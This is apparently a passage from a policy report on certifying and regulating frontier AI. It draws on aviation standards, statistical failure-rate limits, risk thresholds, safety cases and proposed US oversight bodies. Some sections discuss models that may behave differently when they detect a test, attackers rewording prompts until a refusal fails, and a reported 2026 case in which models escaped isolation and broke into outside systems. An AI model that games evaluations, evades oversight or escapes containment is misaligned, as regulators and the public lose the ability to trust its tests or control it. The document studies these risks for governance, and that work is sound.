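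Anthropic may still be a "large frontier developer" under SB 53. A company qualifies if it had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the compute threshold. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that Anthropic's largest models may have crossed that threshold. But the duties to publish test summaries and report incidents apply only to frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 encourages Anthropic to report incidents but does not require it to. Anthropic can still follow its framework for that model, but California could not fine it for failing to.

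The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a less intensively trained model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ more for reinforcement learning:

6 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵

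The model's training compute is nine times the EU's threshold but 10 per cent below California's. Its developer could therefore have to give the AI Office a full report on the model's risks without having to give California any report on it.

A fixed threshold will also cover less over time if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, barely enough to reach even the EU's threshold.

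One way to avoid the threshold is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, often at much lower cost. New York's original act covered models made this way, but the 2026 amendments removed that clause.

California's legislators expected their definition to become outdated, so the state's Department of Technology must review it every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. They would struggle to do so now because, according to Kaplan, public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high. Unlike an aviation inspector, who can see that a machine is an aircraft, a California official may have to ask the company that trained a model whether SB 53 covers it.

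## What testing can certify about machine learning

A regulator could overrule an AI developer much more easily if it had a test that both sides trusted and a limit for the result. Lawmakers can require both, but someone has to know how to write them. Aviation regulators have been working on an easier version of this problem since manufacturers began proposing neural networks for aircraft. It is easier because each network has one task and known operating conditions, but regulators still plan to accept these networks only where a failure would do limited harm.

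### Why engineers cannot trace a neural network

DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA accepts, requires engineers to trace requirements to code and tests, and back again. For the most critical software, Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code that doesn't trace back to a requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works.

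For example, an aircraft might have to sound a horn if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer writes a few lines of code that compare the altitude with 500 and check the gear. Testers try 499 feet and 501 feet, each with the gear up and then down. If a reviewer finds another line that silences the horn at high speed, the engineer has to say which requirement it implements.

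In a neural network that finds runways in camera images, no line of code defines a runway. Training adjusts the network's weights, perhaps millions of them, until its outputs match a set of examples, and an engineer can't point to the weight that carries out a particular requirement.

Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either. In ordinary software, this measurement reveals instructions that no test has reached. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test image can therefore give 100 per cent coverage while providing almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next image.

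Even for ordinary software, tracing can show only that a program does what its requirements specify, and the requirements may be wrong. MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down largely as Boeing had designed it to. With a neural network, engineers lose a good method for finding mistakes in the code, and the requirements may still be wrong.

### What aviation regulators accept so far

EASA's March 2024 concept paper replaces much of the evidence about code with evidence about data and training, an approach it calls "learning assurance". The manufacturer of the runway network would first define the conditions in which it should work, such as daylight approaches to paved runways. It would then collect images that represent those conditions and keep some out of training for a final test. It would also estimate how much worse the network might perform on new images, and check that a little glare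 or noise does not change its output.

EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. In that case, the manufacturer may need extra protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system when the network's output looks wrong.

DO-178C has five assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. EASA said it would not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, which broadly cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It cited limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives. The restriction is sensible, but it depends on the severity of failures being rated correctly. A manufacturer that underrated a failure, as Boeing did with MCAS, could use a neural network where EASA did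 not intend one.

The FAA has started with individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires evidence that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it in aviation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Their main example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a poor suggestion, and the consequence of following one is wasted fuel. The FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance based on the training data, the intended operating conditions and test results.

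A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on a common standard since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports that the first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out |
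|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Levels A and B, for now |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Detailed specifications for the same kinds of system | Generative AI and reinforcement learning |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Not yet settled |
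| FAA roadmap | Strategy since 2024, with case-by-case approval | Fixed networks, starting with low-risk uses | Networks that keep learning in service |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Fixed networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C | Levels A and B, information security, human factors |

EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the EU's AI Act, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step in a longer rulemaking process. In the draft that followed in June 2026, EASA also explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each field of aviation.

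According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the joint standard concentrates on how engineers develop a network and gives too little guidance on how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA wants manufacturers to set requirements for properties of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Regulators of frontier AI face the same choice between checking a company's process and checking its product.

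After seven years, the committee has produced a draft that excludes the most dangerous uses of small, single-purpose networks. Aviation's slow progress is hard to attribute to a lack of expertise or interest, so it is fair evidence that the technical problem is difficult. AI companies might still write standards faster, because an international aviation committee has to satisfy many authorities at once.

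### A network that engineers can check completely

Some neural networks can meet an extremely strict standard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, studies networks for ACAS X, a planned system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The system's designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network trained to reproduce the table needs far less space, but it makes some mistakes, and the wrong advice could steer an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

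Christensen and colleagues trained networks on two simplified versions of the system and compared them with every entry in the tables. The best designs gave the right advice for at least 97 per cent of entries. The researchers put the entries the network got wrong into a small correction table, which the system consults before it uses the network. Together, the network and correction table gave the right advice for every entry, and for one of the two versions they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

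The guarantee covers only the situations in the table, not the points between them. The full ACAS X systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified ones. Even so, the method works because the designers already had a correct answer for every situation and a computer could check them all.

Neither is true of a chatbot. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts just 20 fragments long is:

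50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

No computer could try them all, and nobody has a table of correct answers to compare the results with.

Mathematical proof can also cover every case without testing each one. Researchers proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the size of the network.

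### Finding a danger and failing to find one

When developers test a general-purpose model for a dangerous ability, a test that finds the ability is more conclusive than one that doesn't. If novices who use Calder's model complete a difficult procedure and similar novices without it fail, the model has probably helped them. If both groups fail, the model may be unable to help, or the novices may have asked poor questions, run out of time or lacked software they needed. Far more people will try after the release, and one of them may find a better method.

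The number of testers matters less than whether they think differently. Suppose a model reveals a dangerous ability only if the tester takes an unusual approach, and each tester has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it. The chance that ten independent testers all miss it is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If all ten testers learned the same methods from the same team, the chance that they all miss the flaw could be close to 80 per cent. Aircraft engineers face the same problem of shared causes with identical control channels. A report that ten testers found nothing doesn't show whether their methods were independent, so a regulator would need to know how they worked as well as how many there were.

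A positive result can also mislead. A model may answer textbook questions because it has memorised them, and the harmless procedure that Calder uses may be a poor substitute for making a weapon. But a false positive usually just delays the developer, whereas a missed ability can harm the public.

Test results also go out of date. According to Zietsman, if the operating environment changes for a software tool that engineers use in aviation certification, the tool keeps its approval only if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A similar rule for AI might cancel a test result when a developer gives the model a web browser or new laboratory software, unless the developer could show that the change made no difference. Zietsman wants every document that governs an AI system, including its standing instructions, to state when it expires. He is promoting his own framework,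 and a complete set of instructions does not show that the model will follow them. But an expiry rule would be easy to enforce.

### Best performance and consistent performance

A model that can do something does not always do it. Suppose that a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 97 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is:

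0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a model scores 97 per cent on a benchmark that allows one try at each question, a user who relies on it ten times would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Repeated tries can also make a rare ability more useful. If a model solves a hard problem only 2 per cent of the time, someone who can recognise the right answer has about a 64 per cent chance of getting it within 50 tries.

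A safety regulator needs to know both the best and the worst a model can do, because a developer that reports only an average score for each test could understate the danger and overstate the protection. An attacker can ask the same question 50 times and use the best answer, so the model's best performance matters more in a test of a dangerous ability. In a test of a safeguard, its worst performance matters more, because the attacker gets the answer even if the model refuses 49 times and complies once.

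Refusals seem particularly unstable. Stanovsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that small changes in how a harmful request was written made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite this result as proof that unsafe systems can pass benchmarks. Perl co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first. The result is still a good reason to test many versions of each request.

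### Models that behave differently under test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it will after release. This assumption may be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive the tester. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, describe artificial situations or come in a recognisable format. A model could learn during training to respond more cautiously to such text. A model that pursued a goal its developers did not want could also have a reason to hide that goal when it detected a test.

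Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more clean results. The deception came to light after researchers measured emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly make their tests look more like real use and monitor the model after release, but they cannot safely wait for a real attempt to build a weapon to find out whether the model will still refuse to help.

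Researchers in a field called interpretability hope to get around the problem by examining what happens inside the model. An engineer who could read a network's reasons would get some of what DO-178C reviewers get from reading code. For aircraft, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. A heatmap might reveal that a runway detector was relying on the sky instead of the runway. It would be much harder to tell from a chatbot's internal activity whether the model had recognised a test.

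A regulator could ask developers to use such tools as an additional check. But it could not accept a clean result as proof that a model was safe unless someone had shown that the tool reliably detected the behaviour in question.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

Even if a model behaved the same way everywhere, testers would need a great many trials to show that a failure is rare. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became unlikely, by convention less than 5 per cent:

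(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of p, this gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If one of the 300 trials fails, that upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The table applies the rule to aviation's limits, assuming that each trial is one hour of operation.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed, one trial at a time |
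|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 ("major") | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million ("hazardous") | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion ("catastrophic") | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Aircraft engineers avoid the last row by measuring how often components fail and combining the rates. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its neurons do not fail separately at known rates.

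Chatbots can be tested faster than aircraft. A thousand copies of a model, each answering one prompt a second, would get through three billion prompts in about 35 days. But someone would have to judge the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, people would have three million false alarms to check.

The trials must also be independent, and prompts that a computer generates in bulk rarely are. If a developer writes 1,000 dangerous requests and then produces three million rewordings of each, it may learn little about requests outside the original 1,000. In the worst case it has only 1,000 independent trials, which would support a limit no stricter than about 1 in 330.

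Studies with human volunteers are slower still. A laboratory study with 300 novices would be large, and even if none of them succeeded, the true success rate could be almost 1 per cent. That might be far too high if thousands of people tried.

### A certificate for a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose that governments certify AI systems statistically. An authority would first set a maximum failure rate and define the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then test the system by sampling, and the system would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was within the limit. The developer would no longer set its own pass mark, and a regulator could repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

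They illustrate this with a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes an image in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer without waiting for it to happen. The tester repeats this for many images and averages the results.

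This method has performed well in small trials. On the collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. On language models with random typing errors in the prompt, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee, but the estimates were still close. In one case, the estimated share of correct answers was 94.44 per cent and the true share was 94.61 per cent.

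An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is one failure in 20, but it is 1.7 million times as large as the limit of one in a billion that Levy and Perl use in their braking example. They use the example to demonstrate the procedure and report no measured failure rate for a real car.

Their formula for the margin of error makes such a limit even harder to reach. It is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for data of any shape but is very cautious. For a limit of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, the number of images needed is about:

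ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that examined a billion images a second would need 73 years to complete the test that Levy and Perl's formula requires. Counting failures directly, as in the 3/n rule, would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure to reach the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their formula is conservative and could reject systems that are safe enough, but at this limit it would reject every system.

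The procedure also starts from images that the system classifies correctly, so the tester would need a separate count of the pedestrians the system misses in clear images. A regulator could still use a statistical certificate now for a narrow system and a limit of perhaps one failure in 1,000, and it would be more informative than a description of the developer's testing process.

### Attackers and unplanned uses

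A statistical certificate applies only if real inputs resemble the ones the tester sampled. A tester can sample camera glare at random because nobody chooses it to cause errors. But a person who wants a dangerous answer from a model keeps rewording the request until one version works, so those requests may not resemble the tester's sample. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method for this reason.

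Suppose that a model refuses a certain dangerous request in all but one of every 10,000 random rewordings. An ordinary user would almost never get past the refusal. An attacker who let a program try 10,000 independent rewordings would succeed with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attacker could then publish the wording that worked, and everyone who copied it might succeed on the first try. The failure rate in real use would rise from one in 10,000 to nearly 100 percent, even though the model had not changed and the certificate was accurate when the regulator issued it.

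A developer can instead hire skilled attackers and measure how long they take to get past the safeguards. If a team of experts fails for a month, a less skilled attacker will probably need longer. This is useful evidence, and a regulator could set a minimum time, but the result depends on the attackers' skill and the methods known when the test is run. It does not give a failure rate for the years after release.

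Open-ended use makes AI systems harder to certify even without attackers. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that they ask every applicant what task an AI system is for, what the limits of its use are and what people should not use it for. The maker of a runway detector can answer in a page, but the developer of a general-purpose model would find this harder, because part of the model's selling point is that customers will find uses nobody at the company has thought of.

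The regulator could certify some of those uses separately. A hospital that used a model only to summarise patient records could define the inputs, collect a representative sample and measure the errors. A certificate based on those results would be meaningful for the hospital, but the same model would still be available to people who wanted help with a pathogen.

### Whether regulators should set a number

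Frontier AI has no accident record like the one behind aviation's limit, but some researchers think governments should choose a numerical limit for it anyway. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold, because it specifies how likely a given amount of harm may be. They distinguish it from the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

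The main argument for a risk threshold is that it makes a company decide, before it sees the test results, how much danger it will accept. Managers who already want to launch can easily persuade themselves that a result is tolerable. A common numerical threshold would also help a company compare very different dangers, and it would leave engineers free to replace a safeguard with a better one.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Suppose a government allows a model to add no more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and Calder expects 20 people a year to attempt one with the model's help. If the model raises each person's chance of success by one in 100,000, the added risk is:

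20 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 5,000

Calder is well within the limit. If the model raises each person's chance by one in 1,000, the added risk is:

20 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 50

Calder is now at 20 times the limit. The 12-point gap in Calder's study is compatible with either estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and Calder could produce one here without falsifying anything.

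They therefore recommend that companies and regulators use a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds for release decisions. In Calder's case, specialists would work backwards from the government's limit. With 20 attempts a year, the limit would allow the model to raise each person's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. From that, the specialists would choose the test result that should trigger stronger safeguards. They would still have to guess how laboratory scores translate into attacks, but they would do so openly and before a launch depended on it.

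Levy and Perl would go further and deny a certificate to any system that exceeded their limit. Both positions are reasonable for the systems they address. A strict limit makes sense for a braking system because a tester can count how often it fails to detect a pedestrian. There is no such count for AI-assisted pandemics, so a strict limit would rest on a guess. It could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and would look equally precise either way.

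Both papers conclude that developers should not set the limit alone. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it, because the decision involves weighing a model's benefits against harm to people who never agreed to the risk. Only a regulator could also keep track of the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each stayed just within a limit of one in 1,000 a year, the combined risk would be about one in 100. Aviation regulators dealt with this by dividing their overall target among a hundred possible failures of one aircraft. An AI regulator would have to divide its target among competing companies, each of which would want a larger share.

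## Proposals for technical standards or design approval in frontier AI

Before a regulator can hold AI developers to a limit, somebody has to set the limit, choose the test and get the legal power to reject a model that fails. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed several ways to divide this work. Almost all of the proposals are untried, so the best evidence about them comes from other industries.

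When Calder, the imaginary developer, decided to launch its model, it had no official minimum standard to meet, no official list of hazards, no accepted test and no regulator with grounds to refuse the launch. The proposals differ in which of these they would provide. Some would set standards for the model itself, and others only for the company's controls, such as record-keeping and internal reviews.

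### A type certificate for a model

The most detailed plan for design approval is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's type certification process. Each large model would need approval from a new federal agency before training and again before release.

Calder would first report how much computation it planned to use. It would need permission to train if the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Its application would describe the model's design, training data and schedule, along with Calder's safety measures and the security of its data centres. Calder would also have to predict how capable the model would be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each prediction.

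A board of officials and independent experts would check the application, and the agency would then monitor the training. Calder would have good reason to predict the model's capabilities accurately, because overestimating them would mean paying for security it did not need, and underestimating them might lead the board to pause the training. The board could step in, for example, if the model matched the best existing ones after only a third of its training and seemed likely to improve much further.

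While the model trained, Calder and the agency would negotiate the certification basis, which is the list of requirements for the model. The agency would lead and could add special conditions for new features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. If the model learned to browse the internet by itself, the agency might require it to obey websites' rules on which pages automated programs may visit. Calder would propose a set of tests for each requirement.

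After training, Calder would run the tests and argue from the results that the model met every requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and could repeat a sample of the tests without telling Calder which ones. If the model failed, Calder could change it and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a more limited release. If the model passed, the agency would issue a certificate stating how Calder could release it and with which safeguards. The agency would keep inspecting Calder and could suspend the certificate.

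Approval before training matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A regulator that reviewed only finished models would have acted too late to prevent this. Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, officials would have examined the safety and security measures before training began, though they might also have missed the weakness.

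In principle, this plan supplies everything that Calder lacked, but it explains how to negotiate a certification basis without writing one. It gives a few example requirements, such as a limit on biased answers in a standard test, and advises that the requirements be specific, testable and together sufficient to show that a model is ready for release. Its author rates twelve practical challenges and places writing the requirements and finding tests for them among the five most serious.

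### Doubts from drug regulation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a book on the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), raised deeper doubts with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI does not fit this description. A drug company can give a new drug to thousands of patients and count how many develop heart problems, and the FDA can draw on decades of data about other drugs. No developer can run a similar trial to measure the risk that a model will help someone start a pandemic.

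Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators tend to prepare for the worst harm they have already seen, and so could leave a new kind of harm off the list. Companies might submit false test results, and there might be too many developers for one agency to oversee.

*Certified Safe* has a reasonable answer to the last point, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Repeating a secret sample of tests should also deter some cheating, although a company could still have one model certified and release another. For risks that nobody can measure, the paper suggests requiring developers to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's offshore regulator applies the same requirement, but it can compare companies' measures with established good practice.

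The plan does not fully solve the problem of unforeseen harms. It recommends public consultation and studies of new risks, and acknowledges that the problem needs much more research.

Two parts of the plan are also out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the plan's computing threshold, so they could have avoided the process unless the agency made exceptions, which the plan allows. The plan was also based on the assumption that a developer would release a new generation of models every year or two, but OpenAI scheduled one model for October 2026 and released another in November. An agency that had to negotiate a new certification basis every few weeks would either greatly slow developers or start approving models with little scrutiny.

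Frequent releases have one advantage for a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company whose profits depend on future approvals has a strong reason to behave well. *Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing may have acted as it did over the 737 MAX because it seldom needs approval for a new type of aircraft. An AI developer that cheated could find its next model held up in review within months while its competitors moved ahead.

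A certificate for a frontier model would give much less assurance about rare disasters than a type certificate does, because of the limits of model tests. It could still stop a developer that had skipped a test or left its model easy to steal. But the public might assume that the two certificates offered the same assurance.

### A safety case for each model

A regulator could ask each developer to argue that its model is safe, rather than write a complete list of requirements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains how this might work. A safety case covers one model in a stated use, unlike a safety framework, which covers the whole company. It needs an objective, an argument that the model meets it, evidence for the argument and a description of the conditions in which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the model is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

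Calder's framework sets a threshold of 15 percentage points for help with biological weapons. In a safety case, Calder would have to report its model's score, say 12, and explain why a model that scores below 15 is safe enough to release. The case would expire if the model improved beyond a built-in margin, such as a year's expected progress in the software and prompts that people use with it.

As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use an objective that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. An argument has to be extremely strong to support a figure like that. Suppose that Calder's case rests on ten claims, such as that its testers tried hard enough and that its filters work. If reviewers are 99 per cent sure of each claim, and any errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

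0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

There is then about a 10 per cent chance that at least one claim is false. If a false claim would mean a one in 1,000 chance of such a disaster each year, the overall risk is at least:

0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

That is a thousand times the limit, even though the reviewers were almost certain of every claim. A safety case for a frontier model is therefore more useful for finding weak claims than for proving that a risk is tiny.

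The developer would write the safety case, an independent reviewer would examine it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. A regulator could also review the case and make the decision itself, as happens with British oil platforms. If the board decides, the safety case improves the company's thinking, but the regulator has no grounds to refuse approval.

Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence because a good one is hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues reply that an explicit argument makes mistakes easier to find, and that developers can keep using the format as their methods change. Both points are fair, but they depend on reviewers who know enough to challenge the developer's argument. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

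Decisions on individual cases could gradually turn into standards. If a regulator rejected one case because the testers had too little time, the next developer would know to allow more. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI already relies on precedent and has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). A regulator of frontier models might see only a few dozen cases a year, each about a different model, so its precedents would build up slowly and might soon be out of date.

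### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). US brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which writes rules for them and inspects them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

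Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which would be just enough for the testers to meet the 20-day minimum in the EU's Code of Practice.

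The body would supply an accepted test, and the standard would apply to the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call this a potentially reasonable solution but list several problems. The most serious is probably that AI developers would pay the body that judged their models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities similarly paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

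FINRA deals with this partly by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and split the work into three separately funded functions: defining what "safe" means, providing shared testing tools, and evaluation. AI companies would pay for the testing tools, but none of their money would go to the people who define "safe". This should make it harder for developers to buy a lenient standard, but they could still influence it because they employ most of the people who understand the tests.

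The body would also hold secrets that FINRA never had to protect. Its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for foreign spies. It might have to classify some of its findings, in which case developers would know that they had failed but the public might not know why.

The comparison with finance has a more basic weakness. FINRA enforces rules on subjects that regulators have long understood, such as keeping customers' money separate from the firm's, whereas the science of testing frontier models is still unsettled, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. A well-designed body could fund research on testing and run the best tests available, but it could not adopt a settled rulebook as FINRA did.

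### Accountants, airlines and nuclear plants

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers a private board to write standards and separate auditors to check compliance. He distrusts a government agency because the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of almost all federal agencies, so an official who blocked the release of a politically popular model could lose their job.

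Gadinis uses accounting as his example. In 1973 professional bodies founded an international committee to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it worked like a club. In 2001 it became an independent board, whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis thinks AI companies have already produced much of the raw material for such standards in their safety frameworks and internal reviews.

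His own account weakens the case for avoiding government, because the club became independent only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. The SEC's power over who could sell shares gave the companies a reason to accept an outside board. AI developers would need a similar reason, perhaps from a law, a large government customer or their insurers.

Auditors also find it easier to check a procedure than a judgement about danger. Gadinis's proposal is mainly about procedures, so it would set standards for the company's controls but no limit on how dangerous the model may be.

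Other industries provide more direct evidence that companies can improve safety together. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power and conclude that industry groups were central to improving safety in both. They think AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading developers, could also make good use of the companies' expertise.

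But the nuclear and aviation industries also had licensing authorities. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect its members' plants, but each plant also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In aviation, voluntary programmes cover aircraft that the FAA has certified. These examples are good evidence that industry bodies can add to a licensing system, but much weaker evidence that they can replace one, since a company that ignored its peers still had to satisfy the government.

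### What the US government has begun

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a voluntary system for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The government measures a model against a classified benchmark. If the model is capable enough, the developer may have to decide whether to give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it.

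This is a government standard for the model itself, but crossing the threshold leads to a request for early access, not a decision on whether the developer may release the model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority both to set the benchmark and to decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake.

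Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would take extra time, but Liu considers the delay manageable because they already work for the Department of Defense. However, the NSA belongs to the same department, which limits the centres' independence and would make them less free to criticise the benchmark than to criticise a developer.

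Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria would show which companies deserve early access to a powerful model, but they would not help officials decide whether the model was safe to release.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed a separate, voluntary agreement on the companies' own controls, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs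 the administration's AI task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

The auditors are thus due a month before the standards. They could use that month to learn how each company works, but until the standards are in place, they can check a company only against its own promises or standards from elsewhere. Once in place, minimum standards for internal controls would still resemble the rules for a safety management system more than those for an aircraft design.

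### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, goes further. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them.

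Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to their models and facilities. They would check whether the safeguards matched the level. The government would choose these examiners, whereas Anthropic can choose the outside evaluators it has promised to admit. Military contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could also face lawsuits and penalties.

The plan would provide an official list of hazards and a minimum set of safeguards. It would set standards for both the model and the company, since a model's abilities would determine its level, which would determine what the company had to do. The paper does not specify whether examiners could stop a release.

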